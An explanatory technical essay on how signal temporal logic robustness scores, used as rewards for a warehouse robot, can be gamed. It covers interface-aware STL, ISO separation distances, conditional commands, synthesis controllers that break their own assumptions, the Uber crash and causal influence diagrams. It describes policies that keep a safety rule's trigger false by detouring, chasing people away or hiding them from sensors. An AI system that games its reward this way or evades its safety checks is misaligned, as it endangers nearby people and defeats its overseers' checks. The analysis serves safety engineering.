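The arithmetic that favours distance over braking also appears in tests of ordinary software and electronics, and Ferrère and colleagues designed interface-aware STL to deal with it in those tests. In their request-and-grant example, a request or a grant counts when its signal reaches 4. The requests reach 5 but the system's replies only reach 1, so the system grants nothing and breaks the rule. An engineer would expect a score of −3, the shortfall in the replies. Ordinary robustness is −1, because the smallest change that repairs the trace is to lower the requests by 1 so that they no longer count as requests.

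In interface-aware STL the engineer declares which signals are inputs and which are outputs, and then calculates two numbers:

- Output robustness measures how far the outputs could change, with everything else fixed, before the verdict changes. Comparisons on outputs keep their usual margins. Any other comparison counts as plus infinity if it is true and minus infinity if it is false.
- Input vacuity measures how firmly the inputs settle the verdict by themselves. Comparisons on inputs keep their usual margins, and all others count as zero.

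Together they sort traces into four groups, where k is a number that is zero or greater:

| Output robustness | Input vacuity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +∞ | +k | vacuously true |
| +k | 0 | non-vacuously true |
| −k | 0 | non-vacuously false |
| −∞ | −k | vacuously false |

The failed grants now have an output robustness of −3, as the engineer expected. In another trace, the request signal never comes within 2 of its threshold, so the output robustness is infinite and the input vacuity is 2.

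In the subtler case of the car engine, the rule applies only when the pedal angle jumps by more than 10 degrees. In one run the angle jumped by 9.95 degrees, so the rule did not constrain the air-to-fuel ratio. Ordinary robustness was 0.08, which could be misread as a narrow pass on the ratio. Output robustness was infinite because the rule was not triggered, and input vacuity was 0.05, the amount by which the jump fell short of the threshold.

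### Is the measured distance an input or an output?

Ferrère and colleagues apply these measures to engines and fuel cells, not to robots that sense people. The result for the warehouse rule is derived here from their definitions and depends on how the engineer declares m.

Suppose m is an input and v an output. At each instant the output robustness is then infinite if m is above 2 metres, and 0.3 − v otherwise. The input vacuity is m − 2 if m is above 2 metres, and 0 otherwise. Taking the minimum over the minute gives:

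| Trace | Output robustness | Input vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes to 0.25 m/s for a detected picker | 0.05 | 0 |
| Drives at 1.5 m/s in an empty aisle | +∞ | 6 |
| Drives at 1.5 m/s past a hidden picker | +∞ | 6 |
| Crawls at 0.2 m/s past a detected picker | 0.1 | 0 |
| Brakes for one picker and speeds past a hidden one | 0.05 | 0 |

For diagnosis, this is a clear improvement on ordinary robustness. When the trigger fires, the first number depends only on how slowly the robot drove near the people it detected. When the trigger never fires, the infinite value shows this. The crawling robot counts as non-vacuous here, although the mutation test flagged it, because input vacuity depends only on the trigger's side of the rule. Ferrère and colleagues mention a counterpart, output vacuity, which they found less intuitive and less applicable. Output vacuity would be 0.1 for the crawling robot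 and 0 for the other four runs.

Output robustness would be an even worse reward, because the hidden-picker run would earn infinity instead of 6. The engineer could replace infinity with a finite value, but with any value above 0.3, untriggered runs would still rank highest. Giving zero reward for an infinite value would be more dangerous, because the robot could then earn its safety reward only by going near people.

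Because the robot's own steering changes m, the engineer might declare m an output instead. The rule then has no inputs, so its output robustness equals its ordinary robustness and its input vacuity is 0 for every trace. The same hidden-picker run now gets an output robustness of 6 and an input vacuity of 0, which the table of meanings classes as non-vacuously true, so the run is no longer flagged as vacuous.

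Interface-aware STL also lets the engineer leave m undeclared. The output robustness of an untriggered run is then infinite again, but the input vacuity stays at 0 and no longer shows how far the run was from triggering the rule. Ferrère and colleagues recognise that a trigger may depend on outputs, and they say their measure then complements the check for antecedent failure. That check still works when m is undeclared, because the mutation always ( m > 2 ) is the same formula whoever controls m.

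### Other scores for training robots

Most alternative scores address a different weakness, called shadowing. Because "and" takes the minimum, the learner gets no credit for improving any part of a specification except the worst one. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, compare the classical score with three alternatives and their own, SSS. They give each score's formula for "and" and derive "or" from it, since "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)". The same step gives each score's value for a conditional.

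The next table applies their formulas to two instants. In one, the robot passes an undetected picker at 1.5 m/s, with m = 8. In the other, it correctly passes a detected picker at 0.25 m/s, one metre away.

| Score | Missed picker | Detected picker |
|---|---|---|
| Classical minimum and maximum | 6 | 0.05 |
| AGM, which uses arithmetic and geometric means (margins rescaled to at most 1) | 0.5 | 0.08 |
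| Log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation (β = 10) | 6 | 0.05 |
| SoftMax, a weighted average (ν = 1) | 5.03 | 0.05 |
| SSS (μ = 0.3) | 5.99 | −0.29 |

All five scores are positive when the trigger is false, and all five are much higher for the missed picker than for the detected one. Singh and Saha class the classical score, AGM and SoftMax as sound, meaning that the score is never negative when the formula holds, so a vacuous pass cannot get a negative score from any of these three.

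SSS is not sound. Singh and Saha defend this by arguing that a policy can learn good behaviour from a score that stays negative, for instance when the specification is too strict to satisfy. An unsound score could penalise a vacuous pass, and SSS does so near the threshold. At 1.5 m/s with m at 2.2 metres, the rule holds but SSS gives −0.19, which might usefully discourage speeding just outside the trigger distance. This effect is gone by the time m reaches 8 metres. SSS also gives a negative score to the robot that passes a detected picker correctly, because it averages the two halves of the "or" and her closeness lowers the average. Singh and Saha designed the score for walking and hopping robots, and their worked example, a hopper that must move forward without falling, has no conditional in it.

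*Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes when the policy receives credit. Ordinary robustness reflects the worst moment so far, which can hide what the robot is doing now, so the paper scores each step by how close the current moment comes to causing a violation. In its example, a vehicle must always have a speed above 5 or be accelerating, which is the same as "if the speed is 5 or less, accelerate". At a speed of 10 and an acceleration of −2, the trigger is false and the score is 5, the larger of 10 − 5 and −2. The warehouse robot would likewise score 6 at every step where m reads 8. The final reward smooths the maximum with log-sum-exp, which leaves the score almost unchanged.

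*Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) still follows the classical pattern of building scores from minus signs, minima and maxima, so a false trigger with m at 8 also gives a score of 6.

Two recent methods exclude "or", so they cannot express the warehouse rule as written. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) excludes it to turn formulas into control barrier functions, which keep a system inside a safe region. Its score is positive exactly when the formula holds, so extending it to conditionals would again give a positive score when the trigger is false. Meng and colleagues break a formula into timed subgoals and constraints and reward progress on each. They note that extra yes-or-no variables could select one side of an "or". For the warehouse robot, one side would be "keep m above 2", which the hidden-picker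 run satisfies.

A conditional that passes because its trigger never fires does no harm if another part of the specification requires the trigger to occur. In the toaster task of Li and colleagues, a conditional requires the gripper to stay open from the step after it reaches the slot. A robot that never reaches the slot satisfies this vacuously. But the specification also requires the gripper to eventually reach the slot, and because "and" takes the minimum of the scores it joins, a robot that stays away gets a negative score overall. This solution doesn't suit the warehouse, because the specification would have to require the robot to approach people.

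The score's bias towards untriggered runs is much less of a problem for testers, who minimise the score, than for learners, which maximise it. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues, 2020) even provides a way to amplify the bias, by multiplying the trigger's margin by a constant k when scoring a conditional. A reading of 8 m then counts as true with a robustness of 6k. A search for violations tries to lower that number by making the trigger true. A policy trained to maximise the same number would have k times as much to gain from keeping the trigger false.

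## Keeping people outside the trigger distance

A policy trained to raise m can do so without any sensor error, because m also rises when people really are farther away. Suppose the sensors are accurate, so that m equals d, and nobody comes within 2 metres of the robot for the whole minute. The robot may have done any of the following:

- *The detour.* It detects a picker ahead and takes the next aisle, so it never comes closer to her than 5 metres.
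- *The late turn.* It drives towards a picker at 1.5 m/s and turns into a side aisle when she is 2.1 metres ahead.
- *The chase.* It drives down an aisle at 1.5 m/s behind a picker, who hurries away and stays 3 metres in front of it.

All of these runs satisfy the rule, and the check for antecedent failure flags all of them. The detour has a robustness of 3, the chase 1 and the late turn 0.1. Even the late turn scores higher than braking for a detected picker. A robot can also keep people away by parking across the entrance to an aisle.

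The detour would be desirable in a warehouse. The late turn is safe only if the picker stands still, and in the chase the picker has to maintain the separation.

### How much room the robot needs

Suppose the robot takes 0.4 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, it travels 0.6 metres before the brakes act and another 1.1 metres during 1.5 seconds of braking, so it needs about 1.7 metres and 1.9 seconds to stop. It would stop just short of a picker standing still 2.1 metres ahead.

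But a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers about 3.0 metres in those 1.9 seconds. To be sure of stopping before they touch, the robot has to start reacting when she is about 4.8 metres away.

If she steps forward just before the late turn, m drops to 2 almost immediately. The rule fails at that moment because the robot is still moving at 1.5 m/s. If the robot starts to react only then, and she keeps walking, they collide about 0.7 seconds later, with the robot moving at about 1.2 m/s.

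Even with a trigger distance of 2 metres, the rule is quite strict if the robot must satisfy it however people move. The robot would then have to be down to 0.3 m/s by the time m reached 2. Slowing that much takes 1.6 seconds, in which the robot travels 1.7 metres and an approaching picker 2.6 metres, so the robot would have to start reacting when she was about 6.2 metres away. The late turn passes only because the picker didn't step forward in that trace.

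### The separation distance for collaborative robots

Safety standards for robots that work beside people include that possible step in the distance they require. The best-known formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The formula applies to speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot stops before a person can reach it, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) explains. The simplest version is a light curtain around the workspace that stops the robot when somebody crosses it. If sensors track people continuously, the robot can keep working while they are much closer.

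The specification defines a protective separation distance, the shortest distance it permits between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) and *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) both describe the terms that make it up:

**S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r**

| Term | What it covers | Warehouse robot at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 1.9 = 3.04 m |
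| S_r | How far the robot travels before it starts braking | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 m |
| S_s | How far the robot travels while braking | 1.5² ÷ 2 = 1.13 m |
| C | How far part of a body can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | depends on the sensor |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | depends on the sensor |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | depends on the robot |

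The terms with numbers add up to the same 4.8 metres, and sensing and position errors would increase the total. The picker's walking accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 4.8 metres. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives 1.6 m/s as the speed to assume when the person's speed isn't measured. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) attributes that figure to another standard, ISO 13855, and calculates a distance of about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s.

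*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* also calculates the separation for a faster arm, the UR10e. With a top speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 100 milliseconds, the result is 0.236 metres, before any allowance for detecting the person. That looks too low, because it includes a stopping distance of only 50 millimetres. An arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres, which would bring the total to about 0.44 metres. With either figure, the arm needs far less room than the warehouse robot, because a person can't walk far in the tenth of a second the arm takes to stop.

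An engineer can also solve the formula for the highest speed allowed at the current distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. Without the sensing terms, the formula limits the warehouse robot to about 0.6 m/s at 2.1 metres, where the warehouse rule sets no limit. At 2 metres the formula still allows about 0.6 m/s, so the warehouse rule is stricter there. Closer than about 1.3 metres the formula is stricter again, while the warehouse rule lets the robot move at 0.3 m/s until it touches somebody. In that respect the rule resembles power and force limiting, a different mode in the specification, which permits contact as long as the robot transfers little enough energy.

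The formula might also prevent the chase, depending on how the engineer applies it. If the engineer assumes the picker could turn and walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the formula allows the robot only about 0.95 m/s at 3 metres. But *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) notes that the formula uses the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other. A picker hurrying away has no speed towards the robot. If the engineer uses her measured speed, the robot needs only its own stopping distance of 1.7 metres, and the formula allows the chase.

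ISO/TS 15066 covers industrial robots, many of them arms bolted to the floor, so it applies to a warehouse vehicle only by analogy. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2:2025, replaces the 2011 edition and has a clause (4.3) on collaborative applications. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that ISO 10218-2 now incorporates the content of ISO/TS 15066, including speed and separation monitoring. The Robot Report, a trade publication, says that ISO 10218-1 has also taken over some requirements from ISO/TS 15066.

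The ISO (2025) sales page for Part 2 still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a separate, complementary document. The page's summary is probably unreliable, though, because it also lists "refined definitions of anti-bribery functions" among the changes in the new edition of this robot standard.

### Has a robot obeyed a rule it never triggered?

The separation formula deals with the late turn. The detour and the chase raise the separate question of whether preventing a rule's condition from being met counts as following the rule. Philosophers distinguish a command to make a conditional true from a conditional command, and Michael Dummett discussed this distinction in "Truth" (1959).

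A command to make a conditional true applies all the time, and one can obey it by making the "if" part false or the "then" part true. A conditional command applies only once its condition holds. Logicians who study obligation write the first as O(near → slow), "it is obligatory that if near, then slow", and the second as O(slow | near), "given near, slow is obligatory". The warehouse rule in STL is the first kind, since either not being near or being slow satisfies it.

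Parsons (2015), in *Imperative conditionals*, explains conditional commands with an image from Dummett's later work. The order "Attack at dawn if the weather is fine" is like a sealed envelope marked "To be opened in the event that the weather is fine", with a note inside that reads "Attack at dawn". Parsons makes this precise by treating a conditional command as a function from circumstances to requirements. For the warehouse, the function would return "stay at or below 0.3 m/s" when a person is near, and a requirement that nothing could break when nobody is near.

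Parsons argues against treating every conditional order as a command to make a conditional true, mainly because doing so would lose an asymmetry. A conditional of the kind STL uses means the same as its contrapositive, so "Attack at dawn if the weather is fine" would mean the same as "Let the weather not be fine if you do not attack". But the order requires soldiers to fit their attack to the weather, not to do anything about the weather.

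The contrapositive might sound odd only because nobody controls the weather. To meet that objection, Parsons compares "Run if you see the tiger" with "See the tiger only if you run". People have some control over both what they see and whether they run, yet these still seem to be different orders. The first lets you choose what to see, while the second lets you choose whether to run. Parsons isn't sure the argument is decisive, but he thinks it needs an answer.

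The warehouse rule is a harder case for him than the weather. Its contrapositive is "If you are going fast, don't be near a person", which is a sensible requirement for a robot that controls both its route and its speed. The original may still regulate only speed and not the route, as the tiger example suggests, but a warehouse manager seems to have little reason to care about the difference.

The best argument that a robot obeys the rule when it takes the next aisle is that the manager wants nobody close to a fast robot, and a detour achieves that as surely as braking does. Likewise, a driver who takes a bypass to stay away from a school hasn't cheated the speed limit outside it.

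The sealed envelope supports a different answer, that the detouring robot has neither obeyed nor disobeyed the rule. People usually judge compliance this way. If the building had been empty all night, nobody would praise the robot for respecting the speed limit around people.

It also fits another of Parsons's examples. You are ordered to attack at dawn if the weather is fine, but you see a forecast of certain rain and take a powerful sleeping pill. It rains, so you haven't disobeyed, even though you would have slept through the dawn in any weather. Similarly, a robot with broken brakes doesn't violate the speed rule while it is alone in an aisle, even though it couldn't follow the rule if somebody appeared.

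The person who took the pill was certain it would rain, but in the late turn nothing guarantees that the picker will stay where she is. The robot needs 1.6 seconds to slow to 0.3 m/s, so if it waits until she is within 2 metres, it can't slow down in time to follow the order. Anyone who might have to carry out a conditional order has to be ready before the condition holds. The sealed envelope comparison misses this because it treats the order as having no effect until then.

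Neither answer seems right when the robot chases a picker away. Suppose a manager has to investigate whenever a worker reports an injury, and he frightens the workers so badly that nobody reports one. He has made the conditional true, but most people would say he has evaded the rule, which is meant for a workplace where workers are free to report injuries. The warehouse rule is likewise meant for a warehouse where pickers can go to the shelves, and it governs how the robot behaves when they do. A robot that drives a picker out of the aisle defeats that purpose.

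The detour wasn't evasion, because the robot gave way and the picker carried on with her work. The important difference seems to be that the picker gave way in the chase, but the formula doesn't represent who gave way. The trace shows that m stayed at 3 metres, which would also be true if she had finished at that shelf and was walking quickly to the next one. Calling the chase evasion requires knowing what she would have done if the robot had not been there.

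### Controllers that break their own assumptions

A version of the same problem arises in reactive synthesis, in which a program constructs a controller from a logical specification. The specification usually has the form "assumptions imply guarantees", and the program looks for a controller that satisfies it whatever the controller's surroundings, called the environment, do. Since the controller can often influence the environment, it can satisfy the specification by making the assumptions false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of his players gets hurt, and who then injures one himself in the last few minutes.

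*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows at the left and right ends, so a robot can change rows only through the middle column. The controlled robot starts at the lower right and has to keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The other robot starts at the lower left. The specification assumes that this robot will keep returning to the lower left and upper right corners, so it can't block the middle column forever.

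The two robots can easily take turns. The controlled robot waits until the other has gone through to the upper right corner, then goes up and across to the upper left, and they take turns again on the way back. But when Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, a synthesis tool, it produced a different strategy. Once the other robot has gone up, the controlled robot moves into the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, the controlled robot parks in the middle column instead.

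Either way, the other robot can never complete its rounds, so the assumption is false and the specification holds, even though the controlled robot doesn't complete its rounds either. Majumdar and colleagues say that synthesis tools regularly produce strategies that win by breaking an assumption.

One remedy is to judge the controller before the run ends. The maze specifications belong to a widely used class called GR(1). Bloem and colleagues explain that synthesis for this class already uses a stricter reading of "imply", under which the controller must meet its safety guarantees (those that a single bad moment can break) for at least as long as the environment meets its safety assumptions.

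Suppose a controller must grant every request in the next step, and the specification assumes that requests keep coming but that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. Under the ordinary reading, the controller can satisfy the specification by never granting anything, because the environment must then either stop sending requests or repeat one, and both break an assumption. The stricter reading rules this out, because the controller misses its first grant before the environment has broken any assumption. But if the guarantee requires only that a grant come eventually, the controller can again satisfy the specification by never granting, because there is no moment at which the guarantee has definitely been broken. For the same reason, the maze robot can satisfy its specification by standing still.

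Bloem and colleagues also describe a stronger requirement from earlier work, that a controller should never prevent the environment from fulfilling the assumptions made about it. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes how a designer can compute in advance the positions from which a controller could make the safety assumptions false, and check whether any are unexpected.

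Another approach is to change how the synthesis program ranks outcomes. Bloem and colleagues give several possible rankings as payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters. The next table adds what each outcome would mean if "a person is near" were the assumption and "the robot is slow" were the guarantee.

| Outcome | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
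| Assumption and guarantee both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 | person near, robot slow |
| Assumption fails, guarantee holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | nobody near, robot slow |
| Both fail | 1 | 1 | 0 | nobody near, robot fast |
| Assumption holds, guarantee fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | person near, robot fast |

The standard payoffs are those of the plain conditional, and they give the detour, the late turn and the chase the same value. The error-resilient payoffs favour keeping the guarantee even when the assumption fails. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. With the standard payoffs, the controller may stop serving all planes when a 100th arrives. In the warehouse, the error-resilient payoffs would favour a robot that drove slowly everywhere, which would make the late turn safer but waste a lot of time in empty aisles.

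The cooperative payoffs suit the maze, where the worst outcome is for the controlled robot to ruin the other's task and fail at its own. They would be dangerous in the warehouse, because they would rank driving fast in an empty aisle as worse than driving fast beside a picker. The trigger in the warehouse rule differs from an assumption in synthesis, which a designer states because she expects it to hold and wants it to. The warehouse's operators don't want people to be near the robot, only to be free to go where their work takes them.

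Majumdar and colleagues' own remedy comes closer to this. They require the controller to be non-conflicting, meaning that at every point in a run, the environment must still have some way to fulfil the assumptions about what it keeps doing. In the maze, this rules out parking in the corner or the middle column, and their algorithm finds the strategy in which the robots take turns. Its running time grows at most with the square of the size of the game, so it scales as well as the usual algorithm.

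The warehouse could similarly require that every picker can always reach every shelf. But Majumdar and colleagues point out that non-conflictingness depends on what the environment could have done at each point as well as on what it did, so it isn't a property of a single trace. If no picker enters an aisle all day, a record of distance and speed doesn't show whether the robot kept them out, because it doesn't show whether they could have gone in. STL formulas apply to one trace at a time, so none can express this requirement. An engineer would have to check it on a model of the robot, the floor and the ways people can move.

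Even then, the requirement is only that access remain possible. A robot that blocks an aisle for an hour and then moves on is non-conflicting, since the pickers can get in eventually. A robot that speeds towards a picker every time she turns into the aisle is also non-conflicting, as long as she remains free to try again.

STL can deal with the hour-long obstruction, because it can set a time limit. If b is true whenever the robot is standing in the entrance to an aisle, the warehouse can add this rule:

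always[0,60] ( b → eventually[0,10] not b )

The robot then has to clear any entrance within 10 seconds. This rule is also conditional, and a robot that never stands in an entrance satisfies it vacuously. But its trigger depends only on the robot's position, so keeping people away doesn't help the robot satisfy it.

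## Keeping the trigger false in the sensors while a person is near

The detour, the late turn and the chase all kept m high by keeping people more than 2 metres away. The robot can also keep m high with a picker 1 metre away if its sensors miss her or its software drops the detection before evaluating the rule.

For the warehouse robot, the signal passes through several steps. The picker has to be in the sensor's field of view and unobstructed. A detector has to recognise a person in the sensor data. A tracker links detections from successive frames, so the software treats them as one person with a position and a velocity. A filter removes readings that look like noise. The software then samples the result at fixed intervals, and the rule compares each sample with 2 metres.

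Designers have good reasons for each step, but any step can leave the trigger false while somebody is near. This is an ordinary sensor fault if the picker would have gone undetected however the robot moved, and masking if the robot's own behaviour caused the false reading, which can happen at nearly every step.

### Field of view and obstructions

Suppose the robot has one forward-facing camera that covers 45 degrees to either side. As the robot approaches a picker standing beside its path, she drifts towards the edge of the image, and she leaves the image when she is as far to the side of the robot as she is ahead of it.

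If she stands 1 metre from the path, she leaves the image when she is 1.4 metres from the robot. At 1.5 m/s, the robot spends 2.3 seconds within 2 metres of her, and she is in the image for only the first half second. If she stands more than 1.41 metres from the path, she leaves the image before the robot comes within 2 metres, so m never falls to 2. A robot that shifts its path from 1 metre to 1.5 metres away from her therefore goes from breaking the rule to satisfying it at the same speed, although she is still well inside the trigger distance.

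Shelving has a similar effect. Suppose a picker stands 1 metre inside a side aisle, 0.3 metres from the nearer shelf, and the robot drives past the opening. If the robot stays 0.9 metres from the shelf ends, it has a clear line of sight to her for about 96% of the time she is within 2 metres. If it stays only 0.5 metres away, the shelf hides her for the first third of that time, and she is 1.6 metres from the robot when she comes into view.

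The robot's load can also hide people, and it moves with the robot, unlike a shelf. A tall stack of boxes on the left side blocks the view to the left for the whole trip. If the policy controls which way the robot drives down an aisle, it also determines whether the pickers are on the blocked side.

### Detection delay and lost tracks

The robot keeps moving while its software detects a person. Suppose 0.6 seconds pass between the camera capturing a person and the software reporting her distance. A robot driving straight at her at 1.5 m/s covers 0.9 metres in that time, so m is 2 when she is actually 1.1 metres away. At 0.3 m/s, it covers only 0.18 metres. The faster the robot drives, the closer it gets to her before the rule's 2-metre threshold takes effect.

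The robot's speed and heading can also affect whether the detector finds her. Blur and vibration can make people harder to recognise, and the heading determines the camera's viewing angle. A detection range measured on a stationary robot may therefore overestimate the range when the robot is turning at full speed.

A tracker can then lose a person whom the sensors still detect. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes such a case. In March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

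Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system tracked her until the crash and reported no sensor failure, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", the class for unknown objects. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions. It then usually predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

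The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. At the speeds given in the report, the car was then about 22 metres from her, and it would have needed about 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking its software allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second to allow time for it to verify the hazard or for the operator to take over. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms.

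The trigger of a rule such as "if a collision is imminent, brake" stayed false for 4.4 seconds after the first detection. The delay came from behaviour that engineers had designed, not from a loophole that a policy had learned. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history when an object's class changes.

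### A filter that misses fast passes

Many robots use a persistence filter, a milder version of Uber's one-second delay. The filter ignores a detection until it has lasted for a set time, so the robot doesn't brake for every reflection.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a scanner that covers all directions without delay, followed by a filter that requires 1 second of continuous detection before it sets "near". Until then, m stays at 8. A person is standing 1.9 metres from the robot's straight path. The length of path that lies within 2 metres of her is:

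**2 × √(2² − 1.9²) ≈ 1.25 metres**

At 1.5 m/s, the robot covers this in 0.83 seconds. The filter never sets "near", so the rule holds although the robot passes her at five times the permitted speed. The result depends on how fast the robot is going:

| Speed | Time within 2 m | Time with "near" set | Rule using m | Rule using d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 4.16 s | 3.16 s | holds | holds |
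| 1.0 m/s | 1.25 s | 0.25 s | fails | fails |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.83 s | 0 s | holds | fails |

A robot that passes a person at 1 m/s breaks the measured rule. It can comply by slowing to 0.3 m/s or by speeding up to just over 1.25 m/s. Speeding up is the smaller change and gets the robot to its destination sooner.

At 1.5 m/s, the filter misses anyone standing between 1.85 and 2 metres from the path. At 3 m/s, it would miss anyone between 1.32 and 2 metres. Someone 1 metre from the path sets off the trigger at 1.5 m/s, but only when the robot is almost level with her. A designer can find this fault by calculation, comparing the filter's delay with the duration of the shortest pass that matters at the robot's top speed.

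### Missing readings and operating modes

A value of 8 metres can mean either that the scanner found the floor clear or that it got no usable reading. When a picker drops out of the data for a single frame, m jumps to 8, and the later steps treat the 8 as a real measurement.

If the software averages the last three readings to smooth out noise, two readings of 1 metre and one missing reading give 3.3 metres, so the trigger is false. A persistence filter restarts its count after every gap. If a detector takes ten readings a second and finds the picker in 90% of them, with independent misses, the chance that it finds the picker in every reading for a full second is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real misses tend to cluster, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Sharp turns and rough floors can also cause gaps.

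Even a perfect reading has no effect if the rule doesn't apply at that moment. A warehouse might restrict the speed limit to one operating mode:

always[0,60] ( ( transport mode and m ≤ 2 ) → v ≤ 0.3 )

This trigger is false whenever the robot is docking or recovering from a fault, even if the sensors correctly measure a picker 1 metre away. That may be reasonable if the robot can only move slowly in those modes, or if other rules cover them. But the policy's actions can affect the mode, for example if the robot enters recovery when it loses its position estimate. Designers should check every mode in which the robot can exceed 0.3 m/s.

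### When samples are enough

The rule covers every moment of the minute, but the software checks it only at the sample times. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) work out when a pass on the samples guarantees a pass in between. They use metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL and has the same kind of robustness score. They also point out that the formula always[1,2] p is true of every signal if no sample falls between 1 and 2 seconds, so sparse sampling can itself cause a vacuous pass.

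Their guarantee needs a limit on how fast the signals can change. Let E(h) be the most that a signal can change in h seconds, and let Δτ be the longest gap between samples. The check then runs as follows:

1. Make sure that Δτ is less than a third of the shortest time interval in the formula, so that every interval contains a sample.
2. Make the timing stricter by widening each "always" interval by Δτ at both ends and shortening each "eventually" interval by the same amount.
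3. Calculate the robustness of this stricter formula on the samples. The recording has to be long enough to cover the widened intervals.
4. If the result is greater than E(Δτ), the continuous signal satisfies the original formula, because the signal can't use up its margin between one sample and the next.

The first case is the warehouse rule with the true distance d and ten samples a second. A robot at 1.5 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s close the gap at 3.1 m/s, so E(0.1) is 0.31. But a run in which anyone comes within 2 metres scores at most 0.3, so at this sampling rate the guarantee can't cover any run in which the robot has to slow down, however well it does so. The run in which the robot brakes to 0.25 m/s scores at most 0.05, so the guarantee would need more than 62 samples a second to cover it.

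An engineer can relax this by measuring each signal relative to its fastest rate of change. If the speed never changes by more than 1 m/s in a second, slightly more than 20 samples a second could be enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a run that fails it may still have satisfied the rule throughout.

No sampling rate is high enough for the guarantee to apply to the measured distance m. A dropped detection can take m from 2 to 8 between any two samples, so E is at least 6 however short the gap. The guarantee requires the rule's score to be greater than E, but the score can't exceed 6. Even if m changed smoothly, a guarantee about m between samples would give no information about d.

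In practice, ten samples a second are enough for a robot at this speed. It travels 15 centimetres between samples, so the only standing people it can miss in this way are those within 2 millimetres of the edge of the circle. A detector that runs only once a second would miss the person 1.9 metres from the path on about one pass in six, depending on when its samples fall.

### How training can select routes that hide people

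All these faults can occur on a robot that has learned nothing, but training makes them more concerning because it can favour the routes where they occur.

Suppose a robot is rewarded for the distance it covers and always slows for the pickers it detects. The braking run from earlier covered 72 metres out of a possible 90, so the robot loses about 18 metres for each picker it detects. There is one picker near a corner on every run. The robot detects her 90% of the time on its usual route, but only 70% of the time because of the shelving if it takes the corner 20 centimetres tighter. Its average loss from slowing down falls from 16.2 metres to 12.6, so by taking the tighter corner it is rewarded for 3.6 more metres per run, in addition to whatever it gains from the shorter path.

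A reinforcement learning algorithm will therefore tend to choose the tighter corner without representing the picker, the sensor or deceit. If the reward also includes the rule's robustness, the incentive is stronger, because failing to detect a person directly raises the reward.

A penalty for collisions counteracts this, but it has to be very large. The tighter corner adds 0.2 undetected pickers per run. If one in 1,000 undetected pickers steps in front of the robot and gets hit, that adds one collision every 5,000 runs. To cancel a gain of 3.6 metres per run, the penalty for each collision must exceed the reward for driving 18,000 metres, which takes 200 minutes at full speed. Some of these collisions also have to happen in training, or the penalty never affects the policy.

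If the simulator gives the robot and the rule the exact distance to every person, no route can hide anyone from them, so training can't select for hiding people. The policy may still take corners tightly and hide people from a real sensor later, but only because training favored that route for some other reason.

### When a policy has an incentive to control the reading

A designer would like to know before training whether the reward gives the policy a reason to influence m. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse such questions with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with a node for the decision, a node for the reward (which they call utility) and nodes for everything in between. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. The choice of a whole policy can count as a single decision. If the warehouse robot's reward combines the distance it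 covers with the rule's score, the diagram includes these paths:

- route → true distance d → measured distance m → reward
- route → line of sight → measured distance m → reward
- route → distance covered → reward

Suppose the robot keeps to its best route and everything else stays the same, but m takes the value it would have had on some other route. Everitt and colleagues say there is an instrumental control incentive on m if this changes the expected reward for every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the reward.

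In the warehouse, such paths lead through m, d and the line of sight. Avoiding people raises m through d, while masking them from the sensors raises it through the line of sight. The reward depends only on m, so it is the same whichever way m reaches a given value.

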